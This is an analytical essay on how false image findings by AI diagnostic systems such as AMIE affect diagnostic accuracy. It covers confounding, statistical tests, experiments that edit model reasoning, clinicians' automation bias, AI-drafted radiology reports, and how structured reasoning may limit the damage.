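### Hard cases as an alternative explanation

The false findings were not assigned at random, so they could be correlated with low accuracy without causing any of it. A doctor is more likely to misdescribe a blurred photograph or an unusual rash, and both also make the diagnosis harder.

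Suppose a doctor sees 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. The doctor diagnoses 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard cases correctly, whether or not there is a false finding. False findings occur in 5% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones. The table gives the expected number of correct diagnoses.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a false finding | 4.5 of 5 | 12.5 of 25 | 17 of 30 (57%) |
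| Without a false finding | 85.5 of 95 | 37.5 of 75 | 123 of 170 (72%) |

Accuracy was nearly 16 points lower in consultations with a false finding, but the false findings did not affect any diagnosis. The gap arose because 83% of the consultations with a false finding were hard cases, compared with 44% of the others.

The type of artifact could have a similar effect. In AMIE's simulated consultations, its first diagnosis was correct in 98% of cases with clinical documents but only 28% of cases with ECGs. The underlying model was also weakest at reading ECGs. If AMIE's false findings were mostly about ECGs, they would have been associated with low accuracy even if they did not cause it. In the consultations with actors, AMIE and the PCPs were both more accurate on documents than on the other artifacts (p < 0.001).

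### The larger loss among PCPs

Hard cases could also explain why the PCPs' loss was larger than AMIE's. Suppose the doctor in the table is a PCP, and AMIE makes false findings as often as the PCP does in both easy and hard cases. Like the PCP, AMIE diagnoses 90% of the easy cases correctly, but it diagnoses 70% of the hard ones correctly. AMIE's accuracy is then 73% with a false finding and 81% without, a gap of about 8 points, or half the PCP's, even though no false finding has changed a diagnosis.

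Saab and colleagues found a similar pattern for image quality. Poor images lowered AMIE's accuracy less than they lowered the PCPs'. If false findings were more common with poor images, the two results may partly reflect the same effect, and AMIE's smaller loss of accuracy after a false finding would not be separate evidence that it recovers well from its errors.

AMIE and the PCPs also made their false findings in different consultations. The overall comparison of accuracy is fair because both covered all 105 scenarios. But AMIE's false findings might have occurred mainly in skin cases and the PCPs' mainly in ECG cases, and the two drops in accuracy would then come from different sets of patients.

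The difference may also come from how much each of them writes. AMIE commented on eight features of the ECG in the chest pain case, and most of its remarks on any image will have little influence on the diagnosis. A PCP who mentions only one feature has probably chosen the one that matters most. The average false finding by a PCP could then harm the diagnosis more than AMIE's average false finding, even if both would recover equally well from the same mistake. Saab and colleagues suggest instead that AMIE's structured reasoning or repeated checks may help it overcome a misreading.

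#### Testing the difference between the losses

Saab and colleagues call the difference between the losses significant, but their methods section describes no specific test of it. One suitable test would extend the statistical model they used for overall accuracy:

log-odds of a correct diagnosis = scenario + a × PCP + b × false finding + c × (PCP × false finding)

"PCP" equals 1 for a physician and 0 for AMIE, and "false finding" equals 1 when there is one and 0 otherwise. AMIE's loss in accuracy is measured by b and the PCPs' loss by b + c, so the test is whether c differs from zero. The scenario term adjusts for difficulty but cannot remove every difference between the groups.

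Whether AMIE or the PCPs lose more accuracy can depend on the scale used. Suppose AMIE's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the PCPs' from 60% to 45%. The PCPs lose more percentage points, 15 compared with 10. But AMIE loses more on the log-odds scale, because its odds of being right fall by a factor of 2.25 (from 9 to 4), while the PCPs' odds fall by a factor of 1.83 (from 1.5 to about 0.82).

Small groups also make it hard to tell whether false findings lower accuracy more for AMIE or for the PCPs. Suppose each made a false finding in 10 of their 105 consultations, and accuracy was about 60% in those and 80% in the rest. By a standard approximation that treats consultations as independent, the two drops in accuracy would have to differ by about 44 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 30 such consultations each, the difference would still have to be about 28 points.

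Since Saab and colleagues did report significance, the groups may have been larger than this or the losses very different. They may also have counted each specialist's rating as a separate observation. Three specialists rating one consultation judge the same list of diagnoses, so counting their ratings separately would make the result look more precise than it is.

### False findings that follow from a diagnosis

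A doctor who already suspects a disease may "see" signs of it in an image, so that the suspected diagnosis causes the false finding rather than the reverse. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) describes an experiment that produced this error in AI models. The models first described a photograph alone, then saw the same photograph with an X-ray that did not match it. In the published examples, the models then added new findings to their descriptions of the photograph that fitted the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray.

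The photograph was the same both times, so the X-ray must have prompted the new findings. In a consultation, the patient's story could do the same. If a man's symptoms wrongly suggest a heart attack, a model may report ST elevation that is not there and then diagnose a heart attack. But it might have made that diagnosis from the symptoms alone, in which case removing the false finding would not correct it.

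The same process can also make false findings look less harmful than they are. When the story points to the correct disease, a model may invent a sign that supports it and still give the right diagnosis. Many consultations with a false finding could then end in the right diagnosis even if the model were poor at correcting its mistakes. If AMIE's false findings followed the story in this way more often than the PCPs' did, its loss of accuracy would be smaller.

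The specialists' knowledge of the intended diagnosis could also have widened the gap for both AMIE and the PCPs.

### Experiments that change what a model is told about an image

There are still good reasons to expect some harm to accuracy. The scenarios required both the image and the history, and AMIE is instructed to cite findings from the artifact when it explains its diagnoses. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change a finding but not the image, then check whether the model's answer changes. Case difficulty cannot explain a change in the answer, because each case is compared with itself.

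Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. The models answered questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans and gave their reasoning. Another model then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present or which side it was on. The researchers gave the edited reasoning back as evidence, with an instruction to trust it, and asked the question again. For comparison, they also gave back the unedited reasoning.

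| Result on yes/no questions | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original reasoning | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy with one detail changed | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 86 of 265 | 172 of 374 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 59 of 193 | 46 of 147 |

MedGemma lost 24 points and LLaVA-Med lost 6. The changed detail caused these losses, because rewording the text alone changed under 3% of answers in either model. LLaVA-Med abandoned about a third of its right answers, but its overall loss was small because it had been wrong more often to begin with, and changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question makes it right. In a consultation, a model that changes a wrong diagnosis usually gives another wrong one, so these accidental corrections should be rarer.

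In other respects, the experiment probably overstates the harm. The edits were meant to change the answer, whereas many false findings in practice concern minor details. Some questions also ask about a single finding, such as whether the heart is enlarged, so a false statement about it almost dictates a wrong answer. A doctor making a diagnosis has the patient's history and several other findings to weigh against the error.

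The image gave some protection. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced it with a plain grey picture, the edited text changed 68.3% of MedGemma's answers, up from 55.9% with the real image. The increase for LLaVA-Med was only from 36.3% to 38.7%. (These percentages, like those in the next table, cover only the questions where the edit implied a different answer.)

#### A model's own earlier statements

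In a consultation, a false finding usually comes from the model itself and stays in the conversation. Bhowal and colleagues tested how much this matters by presenting the same edited text in several ways. The table gives the share of answers that matched the edit.

| How the model received the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "Evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
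| Labelled "Evidence", without the instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Labelled as the model's own earlier finding | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| Inserted as if the model had just written it | 73.5% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-Med was least influenced by text labelled as its own and most influenced by text inserted into its own reasoning. The model can reject the label, but inserted text is the beginning of the answer it is completing. A false statement in one of AMIE's own earlier messages is probably more like the inserted text, though a message from the patient would usually separate it from AMIE's next reply. If so, tests that present a false finding as someone else's remark may underestimate the harm in a dialogue. The difference between labelled and inserted text was much smaller for MedGemma.

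The kind of error mattered too. When the text was labelled as evidence and the models were told to trust it, MedGemma's answers followed 71.9% of the edits about whether something was present, but only 26.3% of those about which side it was on. LLaVA-Med's followed 42.4% and 3.4%. An invented abnormality may therefore affect a diagnosis more than a misplaced one, though a wrong side could still do serious harm if it reached a surgeon.

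#### Correct and incorrect descriptions

If false findings lower accuracy, a correct description of the image should raise it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, tested this by giving four models extra descriptions from an expert-level model. On one set of medical image questions, accuracy rose for all four, by 0.2 to 10.1 percentage points when they answered directly and by 2.7 to 15.1 points when they reasoned step by step. Incorrect descriptions, together with markings on the wrong part of the image, severely lowered accuracy in step-by-step answers.

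These gains reflect more than the harm from false findings, because a good description also supplies details that the model would have missed and may come close to stating the answer. The two models that gained least from the descriptions when answering directly already scored 82% and 87% without them, so they had less room to improve.

An older result suggests that a poorly read image can be worse than none. In *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases*, GPT-4 diagnosed 47.9% of eye cases correctly from text alone. Its accuracy fell to 38.4% when the researchers added the images, and rose to 49.3%, about the same as with text alone, when they also added descriptions of the images. The drop apparently came from GPT-4 misreading the images, although the researchers did not count false findings separately. Accuracy in choosing the next step in a patient's care varied less,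 from 57.8% to 63.0% across the three conditions, with no significant differences. A wrong diagnosis does not always lead to the wrong next step, because several diseases may call for the same test.

A model that first describes an image correctly may also change its answer when a patient insists on a different reading. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a crude fake prescription influenced some models' answers to questions about radiology images, and that social pressure from someone with no stated qualifications could reverse their answers within three turns.

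*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a contradictory statement to a medical case and tracks the model's responses over several turns. For example, it may add a statement that a hepatitis B test was positive to a record with negative hepatitis markers. It checks whether the model notices the conflict, whether unsupported claims persist, and whether the model uses any of them as evidence for its final diagnosis. Such disruptions mainly impaired the models' ability to detect contradictions, update diagnoses and correct themselves, but the evidence cited for the final answer could still look sound. A clinician who reads only the final explanation might therefore miss the model's earlier errors.

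These experiments show that a false statement about an image can cause a wrong answer. None of them changed a finding in one of AMIE's consultations, so they do not show how much of the gap in the AMIE study came from such statements.

### Wrong diagnoses with a false finding

Even when false findings match a wrong diagnosis, they may not have caused it. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a cavernoma, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels, that had bled into the brain. A model reported cysts and the head of a tapeworm larva, neither of which was in the images, and diagnosed neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain. The invented findings are classic signs of that infection and probably led to the diagnosis, but the model could also have arrived at the diagnosis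 first and invented the findings to match.

To judge how much a false finding lowers accuracy, we have to ask what the model would have diagnosed without it. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes another case, an X-ray examination of a patient with a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling at the lower end of the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling, reported many cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Without the invented cysts, it would not have made that diagnosis, but it would probably still have missed the ureterocele. The false finding may therefore not have lowered a score that counts only correct diagnoses. For the patient, though, being wrongly told of an inherited kidney disease could be much worse than receiving no diagnosis.

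Comparisons between models also do not show how much false findings lower accuracy. In *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, Qwen 2.5 had the highest rate of hallucinated findings, at 42%, and made the most errors overall. But its low accuracy may have other causes, since a weak model is likely to be worse at both describing and diagnosing.

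Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,089 published cases and found that the model with the fewest hallucinations was not the most accurate. They defined hallucination as the share of a model's clinical statements that the reference explanation did not support, which is broader than a false finding. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share, at 8.5%, but scored 1.038 out of 2 for diagnosis, below GPT-5's best score of 1.140. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest share among the openly available models, at 13.2%, but its diagnosis was completely correct in only 8.8% of cases.

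In difficult cases, reasoning errors may lower accuracy more than false findings do. *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) sorted 100 wrong answers by their main cause. In 51, the model had identified the key findings but failed to combine them into the right diagnosis. The paper attributed another 27 to failures of perception. Preventing every false finding would have left at least the 51 reasoning errors.

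### The cost across all consultations

The effect of false findings on a system's overall accuracy depends on how often they occur as well as how much harm each one does:

overall loss = share of consultations with a false finding × loss in those consultations

If 10% of consultations contain a false finding, and accuracy is 60% in those and 80% in the rest, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. Eliminating every false finding would raise it to 80%, assuming that the false findings had caused the whole loss. A small gain in overall accuracy can therefore mean a large benefit to the patients affected. In 100,000 consultations, 2,000 more would have a correct diagnosis among the first three.

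The calculation is accurate only if the estimate of the loss is accurate. In the example with easy and hard cases, 15% of consultations had a false finding, and accuracy in them was 15.7 points lower than in the rest. Multiplying the two gives an apparent loss of 2.4 points, although the true loss was zero.

A smaller loss of accuracy per false finding also does not guarantee a smaller overall loss. The table uses invented rates and losses, and assumes that the false findings cause all of the loss.

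| | Consultations with a false finding | Loss in those consultations | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 10% | 20 points | 2 points |
| AMIE, same rate | 10% | 10 points | 1 point |
| AMIE, three times the rate | 30% | 10 points | 3 points |

Saab and colleagues found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the PCPs made false findings, but a study of this size could have missed a large difference. AMIE lost less diagnostic accuracy than the PCPs when it made false findings, which would be a real advantage if it made them as often as the PCPs did, but AMIE would still be worse off overall if it made them three times as often.

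## What happens when a clinician relies on an AI's false finding?

When an AI system advises a clinician, a false finding affects the patient's care only if the clinician accepts it. Clinicians can check a finding by rereading the report or opening the ECG, and they know what to look for. But checking takes time, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers can study this by randomly choosing which clinicians receive wrong output. Random assignment avoids a central problem with the AMIE study, where false findings may have been more common in hard cases.

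### AMIE as an adviser to cardiologists

O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested AMIE as an aid to general cardiologists. They used the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Nine general cardiologists took part, with two assessing each patient. One of the two, picked at random, could read AMIE's written assessment and question it in a chat. A subspecialist then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which of them had used AMIE. None of the assessments affected patients' care.

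The subspecialists preferred the AMIE-assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and judged the rest equal. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4% respectively. On balance, AMIE's assistance improved the assessments, even though AMIE sometimes hallucinated.

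The results are less clear for false findings. The closest measure is "extra content", which covers unnecessary or inappropriate additions. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that AMIE lowered the rate of erroneous extra content, but their results show no statistically significant difference. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* quotes a subspecialist who objected that an assisted assessment mentioned an obstruction to blood leaving the heart, and a drug for it, when the patient had no obstruction. It is unclear from the comment whether AMIE or the cardiologist introduced the error.

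AMIE worked only from text reports of the patients' ECGs, ultrasound scans, MRI scans and other heart tests, while the cardiologists in both groups could also open the images and recordings. A false finding by AMIE in this trial is therefore a departure from a written report, and the trial did not measure how often AMIE would have misread the images. AMIE also had no way to notice anything a report left out. When asked whether the raw images showed anything clinically important that the reports did not mention, the cardiologists noted an omission in fewer than 8% of cases, so the reports were a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

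### Hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed

After each case, the cardiologist who had used AMIE answered a question about hallucinations. The cardiologists reported hallucinations in nine of the 107 cases and considered them clinically significant in seven (6.5%).

Four of the nine cardiologists reported no clinically significant hallucinations, while the highest rate was 30%, reported by one cardiologist. The proportions in the supplement imply that this was only three of the ten cases in which that cardiologist used AMIE. If the true rate were 6.5% for everyone, a cardiologist with ten cases would report three or more about 2% of the time, so one such result among nine cardiologists could be due to chance.

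The variation in reported hallucination rates could also mean that some cardiologists checked AMIE's statements more carefully than others. The cardiologist who reported a 30% rate said that AMIE caused a delay in 70% of cases. Another reported no hallucinations and said that AMIE saved more than half the time in 93% of cases. The first may have checked more thoroughly, but the delays could also have come from dealing with a run of bad output. A third cardiologist reported no hallucinations but delays in 40% of cases.

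The trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues cannot establish their claim that cardiologists who oversee AMIE identify its hallucinations "most often", because the count of hallucinations comes from the cardiologists themselves. A cardiologist who believed a hallucination would have answered "no" when asked whether AMIE had hallucinated. To measure the share that cardiologists caught, someone else would have had to compare AMIE's assessments with the reports, and the methods describe no such check.

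The hallucinations that the cardiologists reported include diagnoses they disagreed with and an assumption about a patient's sex, which are not false findings. The clearest false finding was hypertrabeculation, an excess of muscle strands inside the heart's main pumping chamber, which AMIE said an MRI scan showed although the MRI report did not mention it. AMIE withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it.

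This is only partly reassuring, because the cardiologist had to be suspicious enough to ask. A model that withdraws a false finding when questioned may also withdraw a correct one, as some models did under social pressure in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*. But in an automated tally of other cardiologists' comments, five described AMIE as overconfident or resistant to alternatives.

In one of the published chats, a cardiologist asked AMIE why a patient's heart trouble would not be due to poor blood supply. AMIE gave eight reasons. One was normal coronary arteries, an assumption that AMIE marked as "presumed". Another was the lack of typical chest pain in the patient's history, but the trial had left out history taking, so the absence of chest pain from the records was weak evidence that the patient had none. A cardiologist who read the list quickly could count eight pieces of evidence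 when there were at most six.

### Experiments with wrong conclusions

Nine cases with a hallucination are too few to show how much hallucinations harmed the cardiologists' assessments. Other researchers have given clinicians wrong output on purpose, but most tested wrong conclusions, such as a diagnosis or a cancer risk, rather than false findings. A clinician can check a finding by looking at the right part of the image, but has to weigh all the evidence again to check a conclusion.

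In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
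|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so these drops do not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. Correct suggestions may account for some of the gap by raising accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

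In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure, based on symptoms, examination results, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one.

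The biased models followed irrelevant patterns. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also received a heatmap showing which part of the X-ray the model had relied on. For an elderly patient, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia and should have been a warning. But the accuracy of clinicians with heatmaps fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better than the drop without them.

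A heatmap is a kind of evidence, but it is not a statement that a finding is present. The experiment therefore tested wrong diagnoses with a poor justification rather than false findings.

#### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

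| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the reasoning score was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The harm was probably larger in the three altered cases, at about 28 points if the scores cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the unaltered ones. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

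The trial mainly tested the effect of wrong conclusions, because the errors were in the recommendations and the physicians still had the facts of the case. A false finding could be more harmful if the clinician can't easily check it, such as when a patient describes an ECG over the phone.

Wrong advice can also change what clinicians do without changing how they read an image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) read breast images with wrong risk estimates from a language model. Their accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category did not fall significantly, but their accuracy in choosing what to do next did, so a trial that scores only the diagnosis would not detect this harm. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed management to follow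 the wrong estimate.

### Experiments with false findings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the most direct test of a false finding. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 scans of the brain's arteries, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks were false and pointed to harmless variations, such as an artery that splits and rejoins.

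For scans with a false AI mark, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The main weakness is that the study had only nine readers in three groups, so one unusually trusting or sceptical reader could have a large effect.

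In another experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026, *Automation bias in action*) had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had falsely marked areas as suspicious on 14 of them. Surprisingly, the readers' specificity on those 14 (the share of normal mammograms they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with the false marks.

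The false marks may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the tool made three false marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for follow-up without AI, but only two did so with it. A reader already worried about a shadow might relax on seeing such a low score. Other explanations are possible. The readers' unaided specificity was so low that it had little room to fall, and they all read with AI second, after seeing the mammograms once.

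Experience may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The mammography readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the very experienced readers in the aneurysm study also resisted the false marks. However, experience did not protect the mammography readers from the tool's omissions. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the tool had failed to mark.

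The mammography researchers advise companies to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, but not to increase the number of marks. That may be hard, since making a tool more sensitive usually produces more false marks. The inexperienced aneurysm readers did not dismiss false marks, so a setting that suits a screening specialist could be a poor choice for a trainee.

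In both experiments, the false finding was a mark that showed readers exactly where to look. A chat message saying that an ECG shows ST elevation gives readers less help with checking, and may come with a persuasive explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier research mostly assessed whether models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence physicians. It is therefore uncertain how far the results for marks apply to conversation.

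### When the benefits outweigh the errors

An AI system that sometimes misleads clinicians can still make them more accurate overall. The balance depends on how often its output is right:

change in accuracy = share of right output × gain − share of wrong output × loss

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports how accurately participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI system's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. With these gains and losses, the AI would raise participants' average accuracy if it was right in more than about 26% of cases, and students' if it was right in more than about 42%.

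The figures from Jabbour and colleagues are much less favourable. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so clinicians would be worse off than without AI if more than about one prediction in five came from the biased model. The difference between the studies may be partly because participants in the X-ray study gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's output, and having their own answer may have protected them.

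Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI system when it is right. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher. The physicians would have done better on those six cases if they had trusted the model more. A warning that made clinicians distrust all AI output would prevent some errors and cause others.

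### AI-drafted radiology reports

A draft report makes a false finding especially easy to accept. If the radiologist does nothing, the false sentence stays in the report, and the patient's other doctors will probably believe it.

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts written by GPT-4, half of which contained one to three planted errors. They took 435 seconds on average to edit a draft, compared with 573 seconds when starting from a standard template, with no significant difference in clinically significant errors. This suggests that the radiologists caught many of the planted errors, though a study with three readers could easily miss a moderate increase in errors in the final reports.

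Results from ordinary practice are also encouraging. In *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, Morton reports on a study led by Jonathan Huang of Northwestern University, in which a model drafted X-ray reports for working radiologists. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, with no decrease in clinical accuracy. This was not a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the planted-error experiments, but the errors in the drafts came from the model rather than from researchers.

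The wider literature is of poor quality. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a systematic review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging, none of which had a low risk of bias. In one large chest X-ray study from the review, radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of human ones. In a brain MRI study, AI assistance cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but the radiologists then spent longer editing the drafted conclusions.

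The largest favourable result so far concerns First Read, a system that drafts reports directly from the images and is made by Aidoc, which sells AI tools to hospitals. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and the independent subspecialists who reviewed the reports did not know which ones had used First Read. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT scans and by 31% for chest X-rays.

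Aidoc itself released the results on 30 November 2026, and Yesil's account names no separate funder. Aidoc has an interest in a good outcome because First Read is still investigational. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read a breakthrough designation, which can speed up review but is not an approval. The blinded review protects against reviewers who favour the product, but not against differences between the cases that radiologists read with and without First Read. Yesil does not explain how the study assigned those cases.

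A fall in total discrepancies could also hide a rise in false findings. The invented figures below show how, per 1,000 CT reports.

| Clinically significant discrepancies | Without AI drafts | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 30 | 8 |
| False findings | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

The total number of errors falls by 45%, as it did for First Read, but false findings rise by 40%. Most hospitals would probably still want such a tool, because it prevents far more errors than it adds. But they would need the separate counts to know whether radiologists should check the drafts mainly for missed abnormalities or invented ones.

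## Can structured reasoning limit the damage?

False findings reduced AMIE's accuracy less than the PCPs', and Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's "structured reasoning or iterative checks" may be the reason. This is plausible because the structure makes AMIE collect more evidence before it settles on a diagnosis. But AMIE also uses its notes to choose its questions and interpret the answers, so a false finding in those notes can distort the evidence that should correct it.

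Saab and colleagues thought that a single elaborate prompt might achieve much of what state-aware reasoning does, but they expected separate steps to give more control over the conversation, track uncertainty more reliably and make the use of images more deliberate.

### A false finding at each step

One published trace shows AMIE's hidden notes beside its conversation with a patient who has an itchy rash. She says the spots are small, red and raised, seem to form a line, and itch more at night. Her husband has started itching too. This fits scabies, a skin infestation caused by mites. AMIE asks for a photograph and then writes that the spots do appear to form a line, as she described.

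If the photograph had shown only scattered spots, the line would be a false finding. Each of AMIE's steps could catch the error, reduce its influence by adding other evidence, or reinforce it.

AMIE begins with a patient profile, which records the main complaint, symptoms, medical and family history, travel and medicines. If the profile records the patient's account separately from AMIE's reading of the images, AMIE can later revise that reading without discarding the account. It can't do this if the profile merges the two into "linear rash". In the trace, the updated profile records only that the patient has provided images, but the list of possible diagnoses describes the line as visually confirmed.

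The profile lists knowledge gaps in order of priority. An entry such as "pattern of the spots unclear" would prompt AMIE to re-examine the photograph. But AMIE can close a gap with a wrong answer as easily as with a right one. Once the photograph arrived, AMIE marked both the missing images and the exact cause of the rash as resolved in its notes. The list then gave it no reason to look at the photograph again.

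The list of gaps can itself be wrong. In another trace, a 37-year-old woman sends her blood results with her first message, yet AMIE's notes still list thyroid tests as information it would like to have. AMIE doesn't discuss the results until she asks about them later, when it reports that her thyroid-stimulating hormone is 10.0, above the normal range of 0.4 to 4.0. The error delayed the use of a real finding but did not create a false one.

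After some initial questions, AMIE drafts a provisional differential diagnosis, hidden from the patient. Keeping several conditions on the list limits the influence of any one finding. Lice and contact dermatitis (a skin reaction to something the patient has touched) stayed on the list below scabies after the photograph arrived, so AMIE still had reason to ask about them. But its confidence in scabies rose, partly because of the line. If AMIE had taken the line from the patient's words rather than from the photograph, it would have counted the same evidence twice.

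The model then determines whether AMIE has enough information to stop taking the history. A false finding that clashes with the patient's story may prolong the questioning, giving AMIE more chances to correct the error. But a false finding that fits the story makes the diagnosis look settled, so AMIE may stop asking questions sooner and the most believable errors could be checked least.

If AMIE continues, it asks a targeted question or requests another image, for example from a different angle or in better light. A sharper photograph could expose the error directly by showing that the spots are scattered. Questions can usually only weaken its effect on the diagnosis, and only if the answers could favour another condition. In the trace, AMIE asked about the husband's rash, recent travel and new products. The last question was a fair test of scabies, because a new soap or lotion would have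 pointed to contact dermatitis. The patient had used no new products, but she mentioned a lice outbreak at the shelter where she volunteers.

When AMIE receives an image, it describes it in detail. This helps the patient catch errors, since she can look at her hand and object that the spots do not form a line, although patients usually cannot check the description of an ECG this way. But by this point AMIE often has a leading diagnosis, which may influence how it fills in details missing from a blurred photograph.

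Before presenting its diagnoses, AMIE checks them with further questions until it rates the list as sufficiently supported. These questions are useful if they help distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Asking again whether the itching is worse at night would do little to rule out eczema, which can also itch at night. Several questions like this could make a wrong diagnosis look well tested.

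The final list has five to ten conditions, so a clinician may still notice the right one even if a false finding has pushed it down. AMIE then fills in its form from the conversation and its final notes, and uses a web search for the management plan. The search can show that a treatment is out of date, but it can't supply facts about the patient, such as that the spots are scattered.

Most of these steps compare one statement with another. They can expose a conflict between the reported finding and the patient's answers, but they can all miss a false finding that agrees with the rest of the conversation.

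### How much evidence it takes to recover

An invented example shows how much the later steps can matter. A man has costochondritis, but his history so far makes pericarditis equally likely. AMIE then reports ST elevation that his ECG does not show. Suppose this finding is eight times as common in pericarditis as in costochondritis. The odds of costochondritis fall from 1:1 to 1:8, and its probability from 50% to about 11%.

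AMIE asks three more questions. The man says that the pain began after he moved furniture, that pressing on one spot makes it worse, and that leaning forward does not ease it. If each answer is twice as likely with costochondritis as with pericarditis, and the answers are independent, the odds become:

1/8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1

The probability of costochondritis is back to 50%. AMIE still believes the false finding, but the answers have balanced it.

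The answers might instead leave the probability of costochondritis at 11%. Having hallucinated ST elevation, AMIE could reason that people with pericarditis also move furniture and have sore chests. Asking more questions of this kind would then not change the probability. The table lists some other outcomes.

| What AMIE does after the false finding | Odds of costochondritis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
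| Ignores the three answers and counts a vague symptom as twofold support for pericarditis | 1:16 | 6% |
| Ignores the three answers | 1:8 | 11% |
| Gives full weight to one answer and ignores two | 1:4 | 20% |
| Gives full weight to all three answers | 1:1 | 50% |
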